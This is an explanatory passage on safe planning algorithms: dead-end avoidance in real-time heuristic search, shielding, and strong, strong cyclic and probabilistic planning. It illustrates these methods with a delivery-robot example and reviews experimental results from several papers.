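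No fixed amount of lookahead is enough to avoid dead ends in every problem. Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, prove this with a one-way path that forks, where one branch leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. If the planner can expand k states before it must choose, they put k + 1 identical-looking states at the start of each branch, so whichever branch the planner picks, the goal could be on the other. The proof only works if the agent can't stop at the fork, because an agent that could wait there could search until it found the goal.

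### Keeping a way back

Cserna and colleagues ask the designer for a safety predicate, a test that marks certain states as good to return to. They call these states "safe", but "marked" is less confusing. A state is comfortable if it is marked or if the agent knows a path from it to a marked state. As long as the agent can find a move that leads to a comfortable state, it commits only to such moves, so it always has a known path to a marked state as a backup plan.

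The backup plan's guarantee depends on which states the designer marks. If the agent can stay unharmed forever in every marked state, then every comfortable state is safe. If the goal is reachable from every marked state, then every comfortable state is goal-reachable, and the agent never enters a dead end. Suppose the designer marks P because the robot can't come to harm there. A becomes comfortable, so the robot may turn towards A. If it does, it will never break a rule, but it will also never deliver anything. If the designer marks C instead, the robot will stay out of A.

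The most direct way to find a backup plan is breadth-first search. Simple safe search uses it to look for a marked state up to k moves away, and spends whatever time is left on a search towards the goal. Cserna and colleagues prove that the agent stays comfortable under three conditions:

- it starts in a comfortable state
- every comfortable state has another comfortable state at most k moves further on
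- there is always enough time for a full breadth-first search to depth k

They also prove that simple safe search reaches the goal, but one assumption is that the goal is reachable from every state. The theorem therefore covers only problems where LSS-LRTA\* would also reach the goal.

### SafeRTS

Breadth-first search wastes time on states the agent has no reason to visit. SafeRTS, the main algorithm in the 2018 paper, looks for backup plans only from states that seem promising. It needs a second heuristic, d_safe, which estimates the number of moves to the nearest marked state.

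1. Explore from the current state in A\* order, starting with ten expansions.
2. Take the frontier entry with the lowest f and search from it for a comfortable state, expanding the states with the lowest d_safe first. This search gets as many expansions as the exploration before it.
3. If the search succeeds, record every state on the path as comfortable and go back to ten expansions per stage. If it fails, double the number.
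4. Repeat the first three steps until the time runs out.
5. Mark every known predecessor of a comfortable state as comfortable, update the heuristic values as in LSS-LRTA\*, and move towards the best frontier entry that has a comfortable state on its path, as far as the last such state.
6. If there is no such state, wait and continue the same search in the next period. If the agent can't wait, the algorithm gives up.

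Suppose the designer has marked S, C and G, and the robot can wait at any of them. The map is tiny, so let the stages start with one expansion instead of ten. The planner expands S and finds that A has the lowest f. It then looks for a backup plan from A, discards X, generates P and runs out of expansions. In the next exploration stage, the planner has two expansions. It expands A and then B, which generates the marked state C, so the robot can commit to S-B-C. If time had run out after the failed search from A, the robot would have waited at S.

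The guarantee for SafeRTS requires that:

- the state space is finite
- the heuristic is admissible and consistent
- every move costs at least some fixed positive amount
- the start and the goal are marked
- the goal is reachable from every marked state
- in every marked state, the agent can wait without changing the state

Under these assumptions, each commitment takes the agent to a different marked state, and it eventually reaches the goal. The agent can always find another marked state because the search keeps growing while it waits, and in a finite space the search must eventually reach the goal, even if it finds no other marked state first. This guarantee does not limit how long the agent waits, and in the worst case it stands still until the search has found a whole route to the goal.

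The proof that the agent reaches the goal resembles the one for LRTA\*. Suppose the agent moves from a to b. The update sets h(a) to the lowest f-value left on the frontier. A\* expanded b before the entry with that value, so f(b) was no higher. The new h(a) is therefore at least the cost of moving to b plus h(b), so every loop the agent makes must raise some estimate. The estimates can't rise forever because the remaining cost from every marked state is finite.

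The guarantee applies to a version of SafeRTS that moves only to marked states that the exploration has expanded. In their experiments, Cserna and colleagues used the rule in step 5, which performed slightly better, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### Traffic and racetrack

Both test problems come from the first section. One is a grid of 50 by 50 cells with moving obstacles and bunkers, which the agent has to cross from the upper left to the lower right. Each cell has a 50 per cent chance of being the starting position of an obstacle and a 10 per cent chance of being a bunker. The planner knows how every obstacle moves, and the marked states are those in which the agent is inside a bunker. The other problem is the racetrack, where the marked states are those with zero velocity. The racetrack is harder in one respect, because the heuristic favours high speeds and so steers the vehicle towards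 crashes.

Cserna and colleagues used 100 random traffic problems and 25 starting positions on each of three racetracks. A run counted as a failure if it exceeded 10 minutes of processor time or 20 GB of memory. They varied the time available for each action by changing the number of expansions the planner could make.

| Algorithm | How it looks for marked states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LSS-LRTA\* | not at all | still hit obstacles with 1,000 expansions per action |
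| Simple safe search | breadth-first, to a depth of 10 | much safer than LSS-LRTA\*, with a few failures when actions were short |
| S0 | notices them while exploring | safer than LSS-LRTA\*, but not reliable |
| SafeRTS | separate searches from promising states | never failed |

The poor result for S0 shows that the agent has to search for backup plans deliberately, and that recording the marked states that the main search happens to pass isn't enough.

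SafeRTS had a perfect record in the traffic tests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Many runs started outside a bunker, obstacles might cut a bunker off from the goal, and waiting changes the state because the obstacles keep moving. The record is therefore evidence only about problems of this kind.

### What a backup plan costs

In *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) measured how hard it is to find backup plans. They designed a problem called Airspace, in which an agent flies towards a distant finish line and can climb, descend or keep its altitude. The agent moves faster at higher altitudes, covering ten cells per step at altitude 10. Each cell above altitude 1 has a 5 per cent chance of containing an obstacle. Altitudes 0 and 1 are clear, and the states there are marked.

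The table gives averages over 100,000 states at each altitude. An attempt fails if no path leads down to a marked state.

| Altitude | States with a way back | Steps to a marked state | Expansions, successful search | Expansions, failed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 86% | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 11 | 64% | 16 | 21 | 4 |
| 15 | 35% | 25 | 45 | 13 |
| 19 | 6% | 32 | 68 | 7 |

An agent that keeps its altitude for one step has a 14 per cent chance of hitting an obstacle at altitude 3 and a 62 per cent chance at altitude 19. At the higher altitude, the planner must try many states before it finds one with a way back, and each successful search takes 17 times as many expansions. An agent that requires a backup plan will therefore fly lower and more slowly if it has less time to plan.

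The planner could also try to detect and avoid dead ends, but that is harder. A state is goal-reachable if at least one of its successors is, so a single path to the goal is enough proof, whereas a state is a dead end only if all its successors are. For the robot, the planner needs only the lift to prove that B is goal-reachable, but to prove that A is a dead end, it has to rule out X, P and everything that P leads to. In a large model, the planner may run out of time before it finishes this work, and then it can't tell whether the state is a dead end.

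Cserna and colleagues tried storing the dead ends that failed searches had exposed. This made no significant difference, because SafeRTS had been using only 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of its expansions on known dead ends.

They made a bigger improvement with a new framework, RTFS, which finishes exploring first and spends the rest of the period looking for backup plans. SafeRTS alternates between the two, so it sometimes looks for a backup plan from a state that exploration soon passes. Any path from that state to a marked state beyond the frontier has to cross the frontier, so the search is shorter if it starts at the frontier, and a success there still makes the earlier state comfortable.

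RTFS flew faster than SafeRTS in Airspace when it divided its effort equally between exploring and finding backup plans. On one racetrack, SafeRTS reached the goal sooner unless the planning periods were long, and in traffic neither was clearly better. All the planners in these tests avoided every dead end. In a version of Airspace with fewer obstacles, a tuned RTFS performed twice as well as the original. It spent 10 per cent of its expansions on exploring and 90 per cent on backup plans, so searching for backup plans can make an agent faster as well as safer.

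### Inevitable collisions

Roboticists have a name for states that are not yet forbidden but no longer safe. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, define such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. The definition takes account of how both the robot and the obstacles move. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) writes it roughly as

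{x : every feasible path from x passes through a forbidden state}

If collisions are the only forbidden states, these are exactly the states that are not safe.

The number of these states depends on speed. Suppose a racetrack vehicle lowers its speed by one unit before each move. From a speed of 5 it covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells before it stops, and from a speed of 10 it covers 45. In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a planning textbook, LaValle shows that the region in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed. For a system that can stop instantly, such as the delivery robot, the region contains only the obstacle.

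LaValle also describes a car that can't reverse and has driven into a blind alley. It can stop before it hits anything, so it isn't in an inevitable collision state, but it is trapped in a safe dead end, like the robot at P. A planner that avoids only inevitable collision states won't keep the car out of the alley.

The full set of inevitable collision states is hard to compute. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations either rule out too many states or don't guarantee safety. An agent can avoid computing the set by keeping a backup plan, which requires only one collision-free path from its current state. For most ground vehicles, this path can end in a full stop. Cserna's dissertation applies this to a simulated self-driving car that always keeps a plan for coming to a halt. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so the 2024 paper on fixed-wing flight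 uses closed paths that the aircraft can fly repeatedly without hitting the terrain.

Sometimes no such path can give full safety. A robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't rule out that something will drive into it. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi therefore prove a weaker property, passive motion safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest. This guarantee covers only what the robot does, so a person it has stopped in front of may still get hurt.

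### Moving between safe states

An agent may also face events it can't control or predict. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, call a state safe if no sequence of outside events can turn it into a dead end. In the terms used here, the state is goal-reachable and stays so however long the agent waits. This condition is stronger than being safe from harm, and P doesn't meet it.

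Their agent crosses the gaps between such states with robust plans, which are action sequences that work whichever events occur. To find them, the planner tracks the facts that events might have made true and those that events might have made false. After each action, it adds the effects of every event that could now happen. It permits an action only if none of the action's preconditions might be false. This method is sound, but it can miss robust plans because it assumes the worst about every event.

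In one test problem, a robot submarine collects samples in waters that ships cross. A ship that has not yet appeared would need eight steps to reach one crossing point and the submarine needs five, so the submarine can go ahead. The ship could reach a second crossing point first, so the submarine stops in the last safe state before it, looks again, and plans a new route behind the ship, which can only move forwards.

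If there is a robust plan for the whole task, the agent executes it. Otherwise it looks for an ordinary plan with few unsafe actions in a row and carries out as much of it as is robust. When it gets stuck, it looks for a robust plan to the next safe state, and if there is none, it waits. If it starts in a safe state, it ends every stretch of actions in a safe state.

Chrpa and colleagues ran this method 100 times on each of twelve problems, six with the submarine and six in which an agent crosses platforms that shrink and disappear. The method succeeded in every run. An agent that ignored events and replanned only when its next action became impossible succeeded in 1 to 98 of the 100 runs, depending on the problem. A planner that computed complete policies for all possible events solved only one of the twelve within half an hour.

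The method fails if the safe states are too far apart. No robust plan can cross three shrinking platforms in a row, because the last one might vanish just as the agent reaches it. An agent with a policy of watching the platforms and stepping back when necessary would get across, but this one waits in its safe state forever.

### Planning the recovery

Backup plans also work when something other than a search chooses the actions. In model predictive shielding, a neural network proposes an action, and a shield simulates that action followed by a simple backup policy, such as braking. If the backup policy reaches a stable position within a set number of steps, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, it follows the backup policy. This is the rule of moving only to comfortable states, with the backup policy in place of a search.

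Braking keeps the agent safe but doesn't help it with its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) adds a short search before braking. When the shield rejects an action, a planner looks n steps ahead, considering only states from which the backup policy would still work. It chooses the plan with the highest total of the reward over those steps and the network's estimate of later reward, and the agent takes its first action. If the planner finds no plan, the agent brakes.

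They call the price of an intervention recovery regret. It is the expected difference between the best total reward the agent could get and what it could get after the recovery action, counted only in states where the shield steps in. For a single state, they show that the loss is at most

2Bγⁿ + ε

B is the largest error in the network's estimates n steps ahead. γ is a discount factor below 1 that shrinks future rewards at every step. ε is how far the planner falls short of the best plan, and it tends to zero as the planner takes more samples. B counts twice because the estimates can make a bad plan look better and the best plan look worse.

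The loss therefore shrinks exponentially, but slowly, as the planner looks further ahead. The experiments used n = 5, and if γ is 0.99, a common choice, γⁿ is still 0.95, so the bound allows nearly the full error. The evidence for such a short horizon is mostly experimental. On the eight benchmarks with moving obstacles, Banerjee and colleagues report an average of 24.7 shield interventions per episode, compared with 124.1 for the version that brakes. Their table of results gives lower averages, about 21 and 90, but the reduction is large in both cases.

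In the hardest of these tasks, the goal lies inside two rotating walls, each with a small gap. By the end of training, most agents with the braking shield could not get past the outer wall. The shield pushed them back each time they approached the gap, so they never learned to get through. Agents with the planned recovery learned to reach the goal. Both methods require a perfect deterministic model for their safety guarantee. The planner added about 0.4 seconds to each step in which the shield intervened.

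### An agent that never leaves

The braking agents never reach the goal because they can't find a way to advance that would still let them return. How often this happens depends largely on how far the agent can look ahead compared with the distance between marked states. Suppose the designer has marked only S and G, and the robot refuses every move without a known path to a marked state. If it looks one move ahead and starts each search afresh, it sees only A and B, which are unmarked, so it stays at S forever. If it looks two moves ahead, it finds the lift and delivers the parcel.

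On the racetrack, the same limit keeps the vehicle slow. A vehicle needs at least k steps to stop from a speed of k, so one that looks only k − 1 steps beyond its next state never reaches that speed. Designers can ease the problem by marking more states, but the goal should be reachable from every state they mark. SafeRTS eases it by saving its search while the agent waits, which works only if the world doesn't change in the meantime.

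Some recent planners report whether a motionless robot needs more planning time or has no permitted way forward. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a planner for robots that explore unknown space with a limited field of view. In each planning period, it returns one of three answers: a certified path to a place from which the robot can see more, a report of failure after searching every option, or a notice that it ran out of time. Given unlimited time, the planner is complete if a finite sequence of such paths leads to the goal. With a fixed time limit, it may run out of time in every period.

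In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a robot may take an irreversible action only if what it knows implies that the action's preconditions hold, so it often has to make an observation first. If it can't establish the preconditions, it holds its position and explains why with a certificate that names the blocked action. Under a condition on what the robot can observe, the certificate proves that no policy obeying the same rule could take that action during the rest of the mission, so the operators know that waiting longer won't help. *SafeCommit* (2026) applies a similar rule to software agents, which act only if the action is safe in every plausible version of the world.

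## Actions with uncertain outcomes

So far, nearly every move on the robot's map has had exactly one outcome. Real machines are less predictable because wheels slip and doors stick. A designer can account for this by letting the transition model return a set of states instead of a single one. If the move from C to D sometimes fails and leaves the robot at C, then γ(C, move to D) = {C, D}.

For now, the model lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities. The robot sees which outcome occurred before it chooses its next move, so the planner has to return a policy.

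### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of solution:

- A weak solution reaches the goal under some outcomes, but perhaps not under others.
- A strong solution reaches the goal whatever the outcomes are.
- A strong cyclic solution may have to repeat moves, but the goal stays possible from every state it can lead to, and a run can end only at the goal.

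They give planning algorithms for all three and prove them correct and complete.

Two example changes to the robot's map each make the outcome of one move uncertain. In the first, the move from C to D can stall and leave the robot at C. In the second, the move from B to C can slip and take the robot to A, a dead end.

| Change to the map | Route through C | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| none | strong, cost 4 | strong, cost 6 |
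| C to D can stall | strong cyclic, cost at least 4 | strong, cost 6 |
| B to C can slip to A | weak | strong, cost 6 |

If the robot stalls, it can always try again, but no number of tries is certain to be enough. When the risk is a slip instead, one slip ends the delivery, so only the lift guarantees arrival.

*AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) explains that a strong solution never needs to visit a state twice, so it takes fewer moves than there are states. Its examples of problems without a strong solution are breaking a coconut, where a blow may have no effect, and building a house of cards, where a failed attempt can undo earlier work.

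### What fairness assumes

A strong cyclic policy is guaranteed to reach the goal only under an assumption called fairness. Fairness means that if the agent takes an action infinitely often in the same state, each of the action's possible outcomes occurs infinitely often (Schmalz and Jain, 2026, *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*).

To see why this is enough, suppose a run under a strong cyclic policy never reached G. The model has finitely many states, so the run would visit some of them infinitely often. By fairness, it would also visit all their possible successors infinitely often, then the successors of those, and so on. The policy always keeps G reachable, so one of these chains of successors leads to G. The run would therefore reach G, which contradicts the assumption.

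Fairness holds with probability 1 if each outcome has a fixed positive probability every time the action is tried. If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of stalling on each try, the probability that it is still at C after k tries is 0.1ᵏ, or one in a thousand after three tries. It needs 1.11 tries on average, so the route through C has an average cost of 4.11, compared with 6 for the lift.

A limited resource can still break this guarantee. Suppose the battery lasts for six moves. The robot needs three of them for S to B, B to C and D to G, which leaves three tries at C, and it runs out of power in one trip in a thousand. If the designer adds the battery level to the state, the robot never takes the same action twice in the same state. Fairness then no longer guarantees success, and the route through C is only a weak solution.

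A permanent fault violates the assumption. Suppose the door between C and D has a 1 per cent chance of being permanently jammed and, if it is not, each try stalls 10 per cent of the time.

| Tries | Still at C, if the door can't jam | Still at C, if it may have jammed | Chance of a jam, if every try has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |

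The chance of failure never falls below 1 per cent, however often the robot tries. After three failures the door has probably jammed, but a robot that follows its strong cyclic policy will keep trying for ever. The designer can add a jammed state to the model as a third outcome. The route through C can then lead to a dead end in the model, so the planner will choose the lift.

Fairness also fails against an adversary. Someone who wants to stop the delivery can hold the door shut whenever the robot tries it. The model allows each failure, but the robot never gets through. Bad timing can have the same effect. If another machine blocks the passage for half of every minute and the robot tries exactly once a minute, the robot may be blocked every time. In such cases, only a strong solution guarantees that the robot arrives.

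The safety guarantee doesn't depend on fairness. A run that enters X does so after finitely many moves, and fairness doesn't rule out any finite sequence of outcomes. A policy therefore avoids X under fair outcomes if and only if it avoids X when an adversary chooses them.

### Computing the unsafe states

When an action's outcome is uncertain, we can treat safety as a game. The robot chooses an action, an opponent chooses the outcome, and the opponent wins if the robot ever enters a forbidden state. A state is unsafe if the opponent can force a win from it.

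The unsafe states can be computed backwards from the forbidden ones. A state is unsafe if each of its actions has at least one unsafe outcome:

```
U := the forbidden states
queue := U
while queue is not empty:
    remove a state t from queue
    for each state s and action a with t as a possible outcome:
        mark a as bad in s
        if every action in s is bad and s is not in U:
            add s to U and to queue
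```

Every state needs at least one action for this to work, so the designer gives G a move that leads back to G.

When the algorithm stops, every state outside U has an action whose outcomes all lie outside U. A policy that always chooses such an action never enters a forbidden state. From a state inside U, the opponent can respond to any action by choosing an outcome that was added to U earlier, and can repeat this until the robot is in a forbidden state.

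On the map where the move from B to C can slip and take the robot to A, the algorithm starts with U = {X} and marks the move from A to X as bad. The robot can still go from A to P, so A is safe and the algorithm stops. The result changes if P is closed and the robot can't stop at A.

| State removed from the queue | Actions marked as bad | States added to U |
|---|---|---|
| X | A to X | A |
| A | S to A, B to C | none |

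The moves from S to B and from B to G by the lift are still good, so the robot has a safe policy. If the lift closes too, B has no good action and joins U. Unless the robot can wait at S, S then joins U as well, and the robot is unsafe before it has moved.

### Reaching the goal in the same game

The robot also has to deliver its parcel without entering X, which makes this a reach-avoid game. To find the states from which the robot can guarantee delivery, the planner starts with a set W that contains only G. It then repeatedly adds any permitted state that has an action with all its outcomes in W.

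Suppose P and the lift are open again, C to D can stall, and B to C can slip.

| Round | State added to W | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | G | none |
| 1 | D | move to G |
| 1 | B | take the lift |
| 2 | S | move to B |

X leads to G but is forbidden. C never joins W because the only action at C may leave the robot there, and C isn't in W. The actions in the last column form a strong policy, and the round number is the most moves the robot can still need. This number decreases with every move, as the goal proofs in the first section require.

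If fairness holds, the planner can look for a strong cyclic policy instead. It starts with all permitted states and repeats two steps until nothing changes. First it deletes every action that could lead outside the current set, and then it deletes every state that has no path to G through the remaining actions.

On the same map, the move from A to X is removed first. A and P then have no path to G, so they are removed too, along with the moves from S to A and from B to C. This leaves S, B, C, D and G. C is now included because a robot that starts there can keep trying. In each remaining state, the policy takes an action that begins a shortest path to G. At S, this still means taking the lift.

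### Finding faults in learned policies

The same analysis can test policies that didn't come from a planner. Developers often train a neural network by trial and error to choose an action in each state. Such a policy comes with no guarantee, and an unsafe run doesn't show which decision was wrong.

In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) distinguish bugs from faults. A bug is a state from which the learned policy can reach a forbidden state, even though another policy would be safe. A fault is a decision that can take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one.

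Suppose a learned policy always drives through C on the map with P closed and the lift open. If the robot slips to A, it has to enter X. S and B are bugs because the policy could have used the lift. A is not a bug because no policy is safe there. Although S is a bug, the decision there was harmless, and the policy's only fault is driving from B to C.

The method of Jain and colleagues first looks for unsafe runs by simulating the policy. Where an action has several outcomes, it favours those that seem closest to a violation. On most of the non-deterministic problems, this found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random, but no variant found any in one domain, a version of Blocksworld. For each unsafe run, a search then decides which of the visited states were safe, working backwards from the end of the run so that it can reuse earlier results.

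The most effective search that Jain and colleagues tested, TarjanSafe, found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. This figure can't be generalised to all learned policies, because for the newly trained policies they deliberately chose the best-performing network that was not safe. A policy may be unsafe even if the simulation finds no unsafe run.

They also tried a narrower check of whether the policy would be safe if it could change at most one or two decisions in any run. A positive answer is useful because it points to a small repair. They expected this check to be faster, but it confirmed bugs no faster and missed many of them. The unrestricted search often proves a state safe by finding a loop that the agent can follow forever. If the loop includes a changed decision, that decision counts again on each repetition, so the total eventually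 exceeds any fixed limit.

In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues go from detecting faults to fixing them in policies built from decision trees. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann instead try to prove an entire neural policy safe. Their method groups states into a simplified model that includes everything the policy could do, and refines the groups as needed. They extend this method, which previously handled only sets of outcomes, to probabilities.

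### Deciding whether one state is safe

This testing depends on deciding quickly whether a state is safe. The backward algorithm processes each transition at most once, so its running time is at worst linear in the number of transitions. But it starts by listing all the forbidden states, and Schmalz and Jain found that it ran out of memory at this step. Their problems have up to 80 whole-number variables, and a short formula can describe an exponential number of forbidden states. They also tried storing sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams, but these grew too large after a few backward steps.

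TarjanSafe searches forwards. It tries an action, examines each possible outcome in the same way, and moves on to another action if any outcome is unsafe. If an outcome leads back to a state that the search is still examining, TarjanSafe provisionally accepts it, since looping through permitted states forever is safe. It often finds such a loop after exploring very little of the model.

TarjanSafe can't record a state as safe while that verdict depends on an earlier state in the loop that it is still examining. Schmalz and Jain exploit this in a small example. Between a first and a last state there are d layers of two states each. Every state has one action, which can lead to either state in the next layer, and the last state leads back to the first. The model has 2d + 2 states, and none is forbidden. But because all of them belong to one loop, TarjanSafe records nothing as safe until the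 end and follows all 2ᵈ paths. With 30 layers, that is over a billion paths through 62 states.

(Schmalz and Jain state the worst case as at least 2ᵐ steps for m actions. Their example has 2d + 2 actions, so it establishes only about 2 to the power m/2, which is still exponential.)

Their own algorithm, iPI, starts with a preferred action for each state and follows the resulting policy. If an action can lead to a known unsafe state, iPI tries the next action. If a state has no actions left, iPI marks it as unsafe. It repeats this process with the revised policy until the policy no longer reaches any known unsafe state or the starting state itself is found to be unsafe.

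Suppose P is closed on the map, and iPI tries A first at S and C first at B. It goes from S to A, finds that A leads only to X, and marks A as unsafe. It then tries B, rejects the move to C because of the possible slip, and takes the lift. A second pass confirms that this policy reaches no unsafe state.

iPI needs the extra passes because, within a pass, it provisionally accepts any state it has already seen, and that state may later turn out to be unsafe. Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state as unsafe, so the number of passes can't exceed the number of states.

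| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | size of the smallest safe policy | exponential |
| Backward algorithm | number of forbidden states | number of transitions |
| iPI | size of the smallest safe policy | number of transitions times number of states |

iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally well on enlarged versions of the problems from Jain and colleagues, and iPI solved almost all of them within a second. Schmalz and Jain also designed a problem based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must avoid obstacles and returns to the left edge whenever it reaches the right. Each move takes the bird up or down and may also carry it forwards. iPI's advantage over TarjanSafe grew exponentially on safe states, but there was no significant difference on unsafe states, because both algorithms could stop as soon as they had ruled out the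 starting state.

Flappy Bird was built to expose TarjanSafe's weakness, so it doesn't show how often that weakness matters. Schmalz and Jain also didn't compare iPI with the leading planners for strong cyclic policies, although they show how to translate the safety question into a problem for those planners. The translation adds an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action in a permitted state, and makes every forbidden state lead only to itself. Assuming fairness, a policy that always avoids the forbidden states will eventually reach the artificial goal, while a policy that can enter a forbidden state may get stuck there.

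### Adding probabilities

In the game, a slip that happens once in a million moves counts the same as one that happens every other time. If the lift is closed and the robot can slip when moving from B to C, it has no strong or strong cyclic policy, but the route through C may still be worth taking.

Suppose P is open and the chance of a slip is 5 per cent. Let p(s) be the highest probability of reaching G from s without entering X. It is 1 at G and 0 at X, and in every other state it is the largest value, over the available actions, of

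sum over outcomes s′ of (probability of s′) × p(s′)

C has p = 1, even with the stall, and A has p = 0. B and S therefore have p = 0.95 with the lift closed and p = 1 with it open.

The equation alone doesn't determine p(P), because P leads only to itself and any number satisfies p(P) = p(P). The planner has to start with p set to 0 everywhere except at G and apply the equation repeatedly, which keeps p(P) at 0.

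If each mission has a 95 per cent chance of success and the slips are independent, the probability that 20 missions all succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. An operator who sends the robot out 20 times a day would lose one parcel a day on average. If the robot took the lift, it would deliver every parcel, at an extra cost of 2 per mission.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability that something bad happens during a run:

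P(the run enters a forbidden state) ≤ Δ

With Δ = 0, this is the same as the earlier ban on X. To see the effect of other values, suppose P is closed again, so that a robot that slips to A reaches G by S-B-A-X-G, which also costs 4. The route through C therefore always costs 4 and has a 5 per cent chance of entering X, while the lift costs 6 and has no chance of entering it.

With Δ = 10 per cent, the robot can use the route through C. With Δ = 1 per cent, a policy that always makes the same choice must use the lift. A randomized policy can choose the route through C one time in five, which gives a risk of 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 per cent and an average cost of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6. This policy satisfies the constraint, although one trip in five carries a 5 per cent risk.

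Constrained planning generalizes chance constraints. The planner minimizes expected cost subject to a limit on the expected total of some other quantity, such as damage or fuel. If the quantity is 1 for a run that enters X and 0 for any other run, its expected value is the probability of entering X, so the limit is a chance constraint.

For other quantities, a limit on the expected value can permit very bad runs. Suppose entering X causes 20 units of damage. On the route through C, the expected damage is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the route satisfies the constraint "expected damage at most 1". But on average, one run in twenty has 20 units of damage and the rest have none. The constraint "damage at most 1 in every run" would require the agent to take the lift.

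It also matters whether the risk limit applies to the whole run or to each step. If the limit is 1 per cent per step, a planner may satisfy it at every step, but the total risk over 100 independent steps can reach about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Tree search under a constraint

In large problems, the planner can't compute these probabilities exactly and often has to estimate them by sampling. If it uses Monte Carlo tree search (described in the section on search algorithms), it needs a way to enforce the constraint while its estimates are still rough.

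One common approach maximizes

expected reward − λ × expected violation

and increases the weight λ while the constraint remains violated. Methods of this kind satisfy the constraint in the limit of infinitely many simulations. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object that a robot has to stop the search and act after finitely many. They also find that dangerous actions distort the estimates. The search keeps trying every action, so the average value of a move includes results from dangerous actions that the robot would never choose later.

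Applying a shield to the planner's final choice doesn't solve this either. On the original map, a planner that ignores the ban on X sends the robot from S to A, since S-A-X-G is the lowest-cost route. The shield then blocks the move into X, and the robot ends up at P.

Zhitnikov and Indelman instead remove dangerous actions during the search. Their robot is also uncertain about where it is, so each node of the tree holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. They represent it by 500 sample positions, called particles. A belief counts as safe if the probability that the robot is in a permitted position is at least δ. When a simulation tries an action and reaches a new belief:

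1. The planner computes the belief after the move, before the robot has observed anything.
2. It samples an observation and updates the belief.
3. If either belief is unsafe, it deletes the action and everything below it in the tree.
4. It subtracts the deleted results from the averages and counts of all the nodes above.

Suppose one action has an average reward of 10 over six simulations, and another has an average of −20 over four. The node's average is (60 − 80)/10 = −2. If the second action proves dangerous, the planner removes its four results and the average becomes 10. Without this correction, the robot might avoid a good position because of an action it would never take there.

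The tree therefore contains only actions that have passed every check so far. A constraint on the expected total would be weaker, because a rare observation could lead to a very unsafe belief as long as the other observations led to beliefs safe enough to offset it.

### What sampling leaves unproved

The guarantee covers the tree the planner has built, which contains only the outcomes the planner has sampled. If the slip from B to C has a 5 per cent probability, 15 independent samples have a 46 per cent chance of missing it. The planner needs 59 samples to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. A planner that reads the list of outcomes from the model finds the slip immediately, however rare it is.

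The check before the observation reduces this problem. The probability of being safe at that point is the average of the probabilities after all possible observations, including those that the planner hasn't sampled. If the average is below δ, at least one of these probabilities is too, but an average of at least δ doesn't prove that they all reach δ. Suppose δ = 0.9, and two equally likely observations lead to beliefs that are safe with probability 1 and 0.8. The average is 0.9, so the action passes the check. The planner won't detect that the action is dangerous unless it samples the second observation.

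Zhitnikov and Indelman tested the effect of this check on a problem in which a robot pushes a puck to a goal near obstacles. They set δ = 1, which allows no particle in any belief to be in a forbidden position, and ran 20 trials with 1,500 simulations per decision. When the planner checked only the beliefs after sampled observations, 20 per cent of the runs were free of collisions and the puck reached the goal in 90 per cent. With the additional check, every run was free of collisions, but the puck never reached the goal. With both checks and δ = 0.7, 70 per cent of the runs were free of collisions and the puck reached the goal in 80 per cent.

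In another problem, a robot on a line must stop in an interval next to a cliff. The interval is 1.5 units wide and the robot's starting position is uncertain by 2 units, so jumping straight there is risky. With only 15 simulations per decision, a method that adjusts λ had collisions in 16 of 70 runs, while the method that deletes dangerous actions had none. But the deletion method's average reward was lower, at −115 compared with −76, despite the abstract's claim that it consistently finds better actions.

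The result was different for a robot vacuum cleaner near a region it had to avoid. Neither method led to a collision in 70 runs, but with the method that adjusts λ, the robot stayed far from the region and never reached the goal. The other method, which deletes the dangerous actions, gave a much higher reward.

A run can be risky overall even if every belief in it satisfies the safety limit. In a mapping problem with δ = 0.8, which allows a 20 per cent risk at each step, the robot collided in 28 of 70 runs. This is consistent with the guarantee, because that risk repeated over 20 steps could in principle leave only about a 1 per cent chance of a safe run.

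Zhitnikov and Indelman also prove that their search converges to the best value that the constraint allows, and that the probability of a large error falls exponentially. The proof requires bounded rewards and a sampler with some chance of proposing nearly optimal actions. It covers a modified version of the algorithm rather than the one used in the experiments. As with UCT, a user can't tell from the convergence result whether a particular search has run long enough.

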